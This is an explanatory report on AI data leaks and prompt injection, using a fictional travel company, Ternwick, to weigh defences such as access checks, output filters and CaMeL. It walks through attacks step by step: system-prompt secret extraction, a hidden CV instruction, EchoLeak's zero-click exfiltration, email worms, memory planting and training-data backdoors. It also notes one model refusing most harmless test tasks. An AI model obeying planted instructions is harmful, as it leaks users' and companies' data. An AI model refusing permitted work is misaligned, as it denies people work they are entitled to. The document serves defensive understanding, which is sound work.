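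If ordinary software at Ternwick compares the clerk's identity with each file's access list before adding anything to the prompt, a file she may not open cannot appear in the answer, however she words the question. Adding "Never reveal salaries" to the system prompt gives weaker protection, because the spreadsheet would still enter the prompt and only the model's training would keep its contents from her. She might ask for an average, or for a ranking without figures, and get an answer. An instruction planted in another document could also make the system send the rows elsewhere.

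That check has to use the clerk's own permissions. Some companies connect an assistant through a single account that can read everything, which is simpler to set up but exposes correctly locked files along with the forgotten ones. The search index often holds copies of passages, so its permissions must be kept current too. If the HR manager locks the folder on Monday but the index doesn't update its access lists until Friday, the clerk can still get the salaries on Wednesday.

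The access check doesn't protect the spreadsheet while all staff are allowed to read it, so Ternwick also has to correct its file permissions. Microsoft tells Copilot customers to assess and correct oversharing. Ternwick should start with payroll, personnel, board and legal files, and look for folders open to everyone. It can then log in as an ordinary clerk and ask the chatbot what a curious colleague would ask. This work has to continue because staff share new files every day, but it removes the cause of the problem and also protects against employees who search without AI.

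Companies often add confidentiality labels, with a rule that the assistant must skip labelled items. Early in 2026 this rule failed in Copilot Chat. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that customers complained on 21 January that it was summarising emails marked confidential, and that Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had seen information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). TahawulTech reports that a notice about the bug also appeared on a support site of the National Health Service in England, which said no patient information had been exposed. The access checks apparently still worked when the labels failed, which is a good reason to use labels only in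 addition to permissions.

### When one customer sees another's data

A model normally carries nothing over from one customer's request to the next, because its weights stay fixed during use and each answer starts from a new prompt. Leaks between customers therefore usually begin in the surrounding software. A program may load the wrong person's chat history, or search an index that mixes several companies' documents. It may also return another customer's answer from a cache, which stores recent results so that they do not have to be computed again. For example, if Ternwick's public assistant caches its answer to "When does my flight leave?" under the wording of the question alone, the next customer who types those words will get the first customer's departure time.

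In March 2023, a ChatGPT bug showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch cached user data. The bug may also have exposed some subscribers' payment details, including the last four digits of their card numbers.

A leak can also expose every customer at once. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 the AI agent platform Moltbook leaked 1.5 million API tokens, which work like passwords between programs. The exposed material included readable OpenAI keys that agents had shared with one another. Anyone holding such a key can run up charges on its owner's account.

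Conventional software testing works better on this problem than on most others in generative AI. Ternwick can create two test customers, give each an invented booking with an unmistakable reference number, and search every answer to one customer for the other's number. It should run many requests at once, because some of these faults appear only under load. If a vendor serves several companies from one system, Ternwick should ask how the vendor keeps their indexes, caches and stored chats apart, and who has tested the separation.

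### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put passwords, discount limits or internal rules in the system prompt because users do not normally see it. OWASP advises against treating the system prompt as a secret. In 2023 users extracted the prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI, and public collections now contain system prompts from more than 30 products.

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested how well models keep a secret. They gave each of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through one connection, a random 16-character code and strict instructions never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal the code. The agent succeeded with 296 models and failed with 50, and the other 17 could not be tested. Many models revealed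 the code when simply asked to translate or reword their instructions.

The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the newest from the leading providers, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They were heavily tested, and a late phase of about 2,700 conversations, aimed mainly at the most resistant models, produced only one more leak. Newer models are not always safer, since GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 revealed the code and the older GPT-5 did not.

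The headline figure could overstate or understate the risk. The list includes many cheap and niche models, so the figure doesn't mean that eight in ten deployed systems leak. The study also counted a model as leaking after a single successful attempt, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number than a meaningless code. On the other hand, the study counted only exact copies of the code, so it would have missed a disguised one. A model that resisted these attempts might also fail to resist others.

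Deep and colleagues compared defences instead of models. They placed three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a second AI system to attack it with ten prompts per round. The attacker kept the most successful prompts, varied them and tried again, for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Software and a second model screen the user's input | 39 |
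| The system prompt forbids revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers set the user's text apart as data | 84 |
| The system prompt ranks its own rules above the user's requests | 247 |
| Security rules stand at both ends of the system prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Never; only fragments leaked |
| Output filter | Never |
| All defences together | Never |

Most of these defences had looked respectable after 25 rounds, so a short test would have misled a buyer. The output filter was ordinary software that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Alone or combined with the other defences, it leaked nothing in six runs of 500 rounds. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.)

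That perfect record is partly due to the scoring. The researchers looked for leaks by matching text, much as the filter did, so a secret that the model reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter could have escaped both the filter and the scoring. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The paper gives too little attention to the row without the output filter, where only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted anything, and the low scores show that none of those answers contained a complete secret. Several weak defences can evidently be useful in combination, at least against this attacker.

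An output filter, like the DLP software that checks employees' prompts, is better at catching known strings, such as passwords, than confidential ideas, and it will sometimes block a harmless answer.

It is safer to keep the secret out of the prompt. Ternwick's public assistant needs a password to look up bookings, but the connecting software can hold the password and return only the booking, so the model never receives the password. If the company lets the assistant offer unhappy customers up to 15% off, a program can decide each discount and give the model only the amount for that customer. The system prompt should contain only text that Ternwick could accept a competitor reading.

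## How can text written by an outsider take control of an assistant?

An outsider can tell a company's assistant to reveal the company's secrets by putting the instruction in text the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a job application. The outsider doesn't need an account or password.

### Why a model cannot tell who is giving the order

When software assembles a prompt, it normally marks which text is the system prompt, which is the user's and which came from a retrieved document. AI companies intend some of these parts to outrank others. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), summarise the ranking in the companies' documents. A developer's instructions outrank a user's, while web pages, emails and retrieved files have no authority. A prompt injection succeeds when text with little or no authority overrides an instruction that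 should outrank it.

This can happen because the markers are tokens like any others. The model has learned to give more weight to text after certain markers, but nothing guarantees that it will, so an instruction in a retrieved email can still affect its output.

NIST likens this weakness to SQL injection, a database attack that programmers can reliably prevent by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no such separation, so the weakness may never be fully fixed. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its permissions on their behalf.

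### The applicant's hidden sentence

David C gives the example of a CV. Suppose Ternwick's HR manager uploads one to the staff chatbot and asks whether the candidate is qualified to be a booking clerk. The candidate has added a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to recommend him for interview. The manager can't see it, but the software that extracts text from the file ignores colour and adds the sentence to the prompt along with his exam results. If the model follows the instruction, she reads a favourable assessment that looks like any other.

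People do plant instructions for AI assistants online. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found 15,387 of them by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and 48 promoted a job candidate.

Most planted instructions probably fail. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages that contained them. Smaller models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's underlying code was left in, which can show that a sentence sits in a hidden comment. A screening tool that reduces each CV to plain text resembles the riskier condition, though judging a candidate is a different task from summarising a page. Much of the planted text was crude and copied from a few templates,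 so a candidate who tested his wording on the model the tool uses might succeed more often.

### From pranks to worms

In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection, for a technique the engineer Riley Goodside had shown on Twitter. A user could get OpenAI's GPT-3 model to drop its instructions by telling it to ignore them. The security company Preamble had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI that May.

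*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces how attacks on assistants developed. At first the attacker was the user, and the usual result was a foolish or forbidden answer. In February 2023, researchers showed that an attacker could give instructions to Microsoft's Bing Chat through a web page that somebody else used it to read. The user was now the victim, and one page could affect everyone whose assistant read it. By October 2023, attackers could hide the instructions in a picture.

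In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm, an attack that spreads by copying itself. Their email contained instructions that made an AI email assistant copy them into its outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants would read them. Later that year, another researcher used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT then kept fetching new commands from a page he controlled, even in later conversations.

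Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A model that resists jailbreaks can still follow the instruction in the CV. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives Ternwick no protection here, because recommending a candidate for interview is an acceptable thing for a model to do.

### EchoLeak: from an email to exposed data

In January 2025, the security company Aim reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and published it in June after Microsoft had fixed it. The attack worked as follows:

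1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. According to Damianakis and Psounis, they were written as routine steps for the human recipient, which helped them get past a filter meant to catch text addressed to an AI.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Retrieval added the email to the prompt, alongside confidential material that the employee had permission to read.
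3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive details and wrote them into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser contacted that address, and so delivered the details to the attacker.

In many earlier attacks, the last step worked only if the victim clicked a link (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). EchoLeak instead used an image address, which a browser requests automatically to display the image. The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

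No customer is known to have been harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research and that customers did not need to do anything. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), also lists exploitation as "none". That entry dates from three days after publication and means that the US cybersecurity agency knew of no attacks, not that it had ruled them out. Microsoft was in the best position to check for attacks, but it also had an interest in reporting none.

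### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that the same kind of theft is possible in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to text from people the company has no reason to trust, and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." The table shows which of the three each of Ternwick's three systems has.

| System | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
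|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chatbot | Yes, the company's files | Yes, including CVs, suppliers' contracts and customers' letters | Only if it can open web addresses or its answers can load outside images |
| Public assistant | Yes, customers' bookings | Yes, whatever a customer types, and travellers' reviews if Ternwick adds them to its documents | Yes, its answers |
| Refund agent | Yes, the mailbox and customers' bookings | Yes, every incoming email | Yes, if it can send email |

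The staff chatbot's risk is the easiest to underestimate. It may be able to leak data to outsiders even though it answers only employees and cannot send email. Copilot was in much the same position before researchers found the EchoLeak vulnerability.

The attacker may be the person typing to the public assistant, so the answer would give him the data directly. The connecting software should therefore fetch only the logged-in customer's bookings. A stranger's review creates a different problem, because instructions in it could affect the answers other customers receive.

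These conditions apply only to data theft. An emailed instruction could make the refund agent pay the sender without revealing any data. An attacker can also use an assistant to deceive its user, as Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant in a Dutch bank's app by sending a customer account €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

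### How many of these attacks were crimes?

Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, 21 of them from 2025 or later. They class eight as attacks on enterprise tools, including Slack, Notion, Salesforce and Microsoft's Copilot. Another seven concern coding assistants, which many companies also use.

The review credits nearly all of the 36 cases to people testing products (academics, security companies and individual researchers), though it does not separate crimes from demonstrations. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, accounts for about a third of the cases. The review describes a case from November 2024 as the first real financial loss. Somebody talked an AI agent called Freysa into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency, but this was not a theft, because Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each attempt to win the money. The review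 also mentions a trading bot that lost around $100,000, but the thief had broken into the bot's control dashboard, which is ordinary hacking.

The main finding is that the attacks have become more elaborate. The researchers divide an attack into seven stages, starting with getting text into the prompt and ending with achieving the attacker's goal. The stages in between include surviving into later sessions and spreading to other systems. None of the three cases from 2023 involved four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. Because the researchers chose prominent cases, this trend shows what skilled people can now do but is little evidence of how often companies are attacked.

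Searches of the public web give some idea of what ordinary attackers attempt. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 instructions, of which only 13 were meant to obtain secrets and more than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content. Google searched copies of a web archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Individual site owners playing pranks or experimenting wrote most of what it found, and it saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Neither search covered private email or job applications, which an attacker would be more likely to use to reach Ternwick.

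There are also signs of more organised activity. The security company Forcepoint found the same wording on several sites, which it takes as evidence of shared tools, according to *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security). *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

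Researchers are still finding new ways to attack AI agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that each broke them in a different way within ten days in July. Confirmed losses at named companies are much harder to find than attempts or demonstrations. Some victims may never notice a theft that leaves every login and program working normally, and others have good reason to keep quiet.

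### Six ways to build an attack

Damianakis and Psounis classify injections by how the text gets the model to follow it, regardless of the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. They collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and grouped the methods into six classes containing 34 techniques. One attack can belong to several classes.

The table compares two labelled samples of attack templates. One has 4,663 from standard tests, and the other has 4,000 from a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

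| Class | What the text does | Standard tests | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives an order or cancels an earlier one | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Imitates the markers or format of a trusted source | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the wording, for example in code or another language | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | Offers a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority | 29% | 67% |
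| Scenario framing | Gives the model a role or an imaginary situation | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the answer or forbids a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The largest difference is in obfuscation, which is rare in the standard tests but common among people who had a defence to get past. Several common tests of agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes. If a vendor tells Ternwick that its product blocked 99% of test attacks, Ternwick should ask which kinds the test included. The contest covered only one type of system, though, so its mix of attacks may not match what a travel company would face. About 98% of the attempts in this contest and a similar one failed.

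Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 publicly disclosed real-world attacks. These were simpler, and none needed more than three classes. EchoLeak combined an instruction worded to get past the filter with a pretext for following it. In many of the 13, the decisive trick was how the text reached the model or how the data got out, which the classification deliberately excludes.

### Text planted further upstream

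An attacker can also plant text in a company's document store for an assistant to retrieve later. Brodt and colleagues' review includes a case involving Agentforce, a Salesforce product that works with a company's customer records. Researchers typed instructions into a public enquiry form, and the software saved the enquiry among the company's sales leads. When Agentforce later retrieved that record, it followed the instructions and sent customer data to a web address on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The researchers had bought that address for $5 after its registration lapsed.

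Text in a store can affect every employee whose question retrieves it, perhaps months after it was added. It can do harm without containing an instruction. If somebody adds a document with a false cancellation rule to the files that Ternwick's public assistant searches, the assistant may repeat the rule to customers, and a filter that looks for planted instructions will not catch it. Ternwick therefore needs to know who can add text to each store, including through forms and shared mailboxes.

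An outsider can also plant text earlier, in the data used to train the model. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anybody can publish. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly changed, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

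The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. The experiment did not establish whether so few documents could teach a model to leak data, or whether the result holds for the much larger models that companies now use. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the provider's selection and cleaning. If that happened, the damage would be harder to repair than a poisoned document store, because Ternwick can delete a file from its own store but can't remove behavior that a provider's model has learned. Ternwick has more control over its own fine-tuning data, but outsiders write part of that data if it includes customers' letters.

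## Which defences against planted instructions work, and how far?

Companies can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text, use filters to catch those instructions, or restrict what the system can do when the model follows one anyway. Training and filters make an attack less likely to succeed. Restrictions limit the damage from an attack that does succeed, but they also stop the system from doing some useful things.

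### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

David C argued in a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre that companies should plan for attacks that succeed, because the weakness may never be fully fixed. No product can remove the risk, so companies have to manage it through how they design, build and run the system.

He mainly advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool connected to it, and then to ask what would happen if the attacker had those tools directly. For Ternwick's refund agent, that means asking what a stranger could do with the power to issue refunds. Ordinary software should set the limits, for example by blocking refunds to any card except the one used for the booking.

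David C also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. Ternwick would never let an unknown emailer search its customer database, so a model reading that person's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule's author accepted, according to The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." A refund agent that can't issue refunds once it has opened an email is of little use, and researchers have worked hard to find less drastic limits.

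Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Companies should log prompts, outputs and tool use, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may reveal the attack. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for the task.

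### How far training has lowered the success rate

The opposing view is that models are getting so much better at resisting planted instructions that the problem is becoming manageable. To teach a model which instructions outrank others, AI companies train it on examples in which a document contains a competing instruction, and reward answers that stick to the original task. Software can reinforce the training by marking the outside text or repeating the user's request after it. All of this relies on learned behaviour, so it gives no firm guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

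Test results have improved a great deal, according to the system cards, or safety reports, that providers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and British and American government institutes. The test used 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on many models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The rate after 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

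In an earlier Gray Swan test in late 2025, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% of the time with ten, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown, but it is probably large.

OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also covers prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. An earlier OpenAI model had the same weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The lower figure matters more for Ternwick's mailbox, because planted emails are indirect attacks. If each one independently had a 2.87% chance of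 success, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 emails.

The risk also depends on what the model is doing. In the September test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3% when it was coding, and in none when it called tools directly. A buyer should therefore ask for results that match its own use, and ask how many attempts the attacker had.

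Anthropic explains a limitation of these figures. Contestants often tailor an attack to the model they are attacking, so models that took part in the contests tend to do worse on the resulting test. To keep the comparison fair, the system card includes only models that the contestants did not target. The 0.1% is therefore the success rate of attacks written for other models.

### Filters and false alarms

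A filter can check text before the model reads it, or check an action before software carries it out. Anthropic does both in its coding agent, Claude Code, so an attack has to get past two checks. VentureBeat reports that in May 2026, adding safeguards of this kind cut the success rate of attacks on a browser agent that used Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%.

Safeguards helped much less in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 three months earlier, in which the model operated a computer through its screen and the attacker could keep trying. According to VentureBeat, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

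Many filters use a smaller model than the one they protect, so an attacker can disguise an instruction in a way that the main model can decode but the filter can't. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that a filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. It compares filters to the firewalls that companies put in front of websites, which catch known attacks but don't repair the site behind them.

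False alarms are another problem when attacks are rare. Suppose Ternwick and its partners receive a million messages, 100 of which contain planted instructions. Their filter detects 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Messages | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter catches 99 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the companies block every flagged message, thousands of genuine customers get no reply. If an employee spends one minute checking each message, the work takes about 168 hours. Someone who has just dismissed 100 false alarms may well dismiss a real attack too.

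Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave only about 100 false alarms, but a stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. Responding less drastically to an alarm may be better. For example, the agent could still summarise a flagged email while the software stops it from issuing refunds, so a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

### What happens when attackers adapt

The 99% in this example would normally come from a test with a fixed collection of attacks, but real attackers can study a defence and change their approach. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, with attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

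Every kind of defence the researchers tested did badly. Adapting the attacks to the defence raised their success rate from as low as 1% to above 95% against two methods that emphasise the user's request, and from a reported 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injections. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who between them succeeded in every scenario. In a subset of those scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time.

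If the filter in the example did as badly against adaptive attackers, it would catch perhaps ten of the 100 hostile messages and still raise 10,000 false alarms. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call filters "useful—but limited", since they stop unsophisticated attacks, which most attackers seem to use at present.

The experiment was deliberately hard on the defences. The testers had plenty of computing power and often learned how close an attempt had come to succeeding, which a stranger emailing Ternwick would rarely find out. The results don't show how the newest commercial models would perform under the same conditions. Five of the 14 researchers had helped to create CaMeL, a competing approach that restricts actions, although others worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have good reason to want training and filters to work.

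A case from August 2026 suggests that the problem persists. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, an outside firm ran 720 tests of Claude Code's automatic safety check and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%, but the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The 720 clean runs are good evidence of a low failure rate for attacks like those tested, but they provide very little evidence about attacks that nobody on the test team had thought of.

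More attacks do not necessarily improve a test or training data. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. New tests keep finding weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding them. When a vendor quotes a success rate, Ternwick should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and could revise their attacks after each failure.

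### Designs that restrict actions

None of the 12 defences set fixed limits on what a system could do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once a model has read text from an outsider, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build in such limits, each of which makes the system somewhat less useful.

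| Design | How it limits the system | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Changing the plan because of what the text says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that require comparing documents in detail |
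| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Tasks in which the planner must read the text to choose the next step |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Tasks whose steps nobody can specify in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's wording before the model writes the answer | Answers that respond to the details of the user's message |

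Map-reduce would suit Ternwick's job applications. A model with no tools could read each CV separately and return only a fixed set of items, such as years of experience and languages spoken. A sentence hidden in a CV might still inflate that candidate's answers, but it could not change another candidate's or send the file to anyone.

Context minimisation defends against instructions in the user's own message. If a customer tells Ternwick's public assistant to offer him 90% off a holiday, the model first turns his message into a search for current offers. Software then removes the message, and the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

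How much these defences limit a system's usefulness depends heavily on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to limit an email and calendar assistant only slightly, because incoming text should seldom decide which actions it takes. A chatbot that answers only requests resembling those on an approved list will reject some harmless questions. An agent that searches a database without reading the results can't detect when they fail to answer the question.

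Fixing an assistant's actions in advance also leaves their content open to attack. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs with ten worked cases but report no experiments, so measurements have to come from CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind.

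### CaMeL and the refund agent

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. It separates planning from reading and labels each piece of data with its source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which would fit Ternwick's refund agent as follows.

A Ternwick manager tells the agent to answer the refund requests in the mailbox and pay those that the booking terms allow. One email contains a planted instruction to send £900 to a new account and forward the last 20 bookings to an outside address.

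1. A planning model receives the manager's instruction and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens each email, finds the booking number, looks up the booking, checks the terms and refunds the card. The planner never reads the emails.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the attacker's email. It labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
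3. A second model reads the email and has one job, which is to return the booking number. This model has no tools, so even if it follows the planted instruction it cannot pay or send anything.
4. The software stores the answer under a name such as "booking number" and keeps the label attached. The program can use the stored value, but the planner still doesn't see it.
5. Before the program uses a tool, the software checks the values and their labels against Ternwick's rules. One rule might require the amount and the card to come from the booking database. Another might require the booking to belong to the person who sent the email.
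6. If the checks pass, the software refunds the card. The program contains no step that pays a new account or forwards bookings, so neither happens.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the plan. The text can still affect which of the existing steps run, because some customers should get refunds and others should not. The guarantee holds however cleverly an attacker words the email, provided the software works correctly and the original instruction is trustworthy. It would not help if the manager copied a malicious sentence into her own request.

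The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the data is true. The attacker could get the second model to return another customer's booking number, and the agent might cancel that customer's holiday if no rule makes it check who owns the booking. He could also lie about why he needs a refund.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical study of such systems, observes that developers often make deliberate exceptions to the guarantee so that the system is more useful, and it advises reviewers to examine those exceptions. For instance, if Ternwick's developers let the planner read any email that the program can't handle, an attacker only has to write such an email to reach the planner.

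### What CaMeL costs

In the original 2025 evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for a system without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop when they tested five models on 112 professional tasks that several agents had to complete together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write its program before it has access to the data, so developers have to document what every tool returns.

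The researchers also ran 949 attack tests on each model in a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates without CaMeL were 36.1% and 24.6%. The rate without CaMeL was 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

These results are probably the best evidence for relying on training. A company that uses one of the newest models might give up about 13 points of completed work to prevent attacks that almost never succeed. But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 does not show that it would resist attackers who adapt. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the test, perhaps because it associated the test's features with attacks. If so, its resistance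 in the test may not carry over to an ordinary mailbox. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do, and for a payment system, preventing one may be worth the lost tasks.

CaMeL can also fail when several protected agents work together. In one demonstration, a database agent returned job applicants' details along with a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the result into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test worked this way.

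Peters-Gill and colleagues built a successor, multi-CaMeL, that makes agents pass instructions and data to one another separately. No attack in the test succeeded against it, but it lowered the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. One of the researchers helped create CaMeL and now works at an AI security company, so an independent repetition would be valuable. If a vendor says each of its agents has this kind of protection, Ternwick should ask how the agents pass text to one another.

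Another successor, CaMeLoT by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. CaMeL would detect a missing step only when it reached the action that depends on it, perhaps after an hour's work. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a mathematical model and tests it against rules such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed". If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of how the plan fails and tries again. The check can reject some safe plans because it has to simplify loops.

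No company seems to have publicly described running CaMeL or either successor in a live product. Commercial systems appear to rely mostly on training, filters and limits on permissions, so buyers are more likely to find parts of these designs than a complete one.

### Which uses can tolerate the remaining risk?

A company can start by identifying the worst thing the system could do if an outsider controlled it, and then ask whether anyone could undo it. Summarising public web pages for an employee who checks the important facts passes this test easily. Ternwick's staff chatbot reads confidential files, but it can pass too if it has no way to send them out, although a planted instruction could still make it give a misleading answer. The public assistant is an acceptable risk if the software gives it access only to the logged-in customer's bookings.

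For the refund agent, the limits on its refunds matter more than the choice of model. Suppose it receives 200 emails a year with planted instructions, 3% of them succeed, and an average holiday costs £900. If the software refunds only the card that paid, and never more than the customer spent, Ternwick would lose about six refunds, or £5,400, a year. The company can compare that with the cost of having staff handle every request. It should also cap the total refunded each day, because a customer who finds wording that works may share it with hundreds of others.

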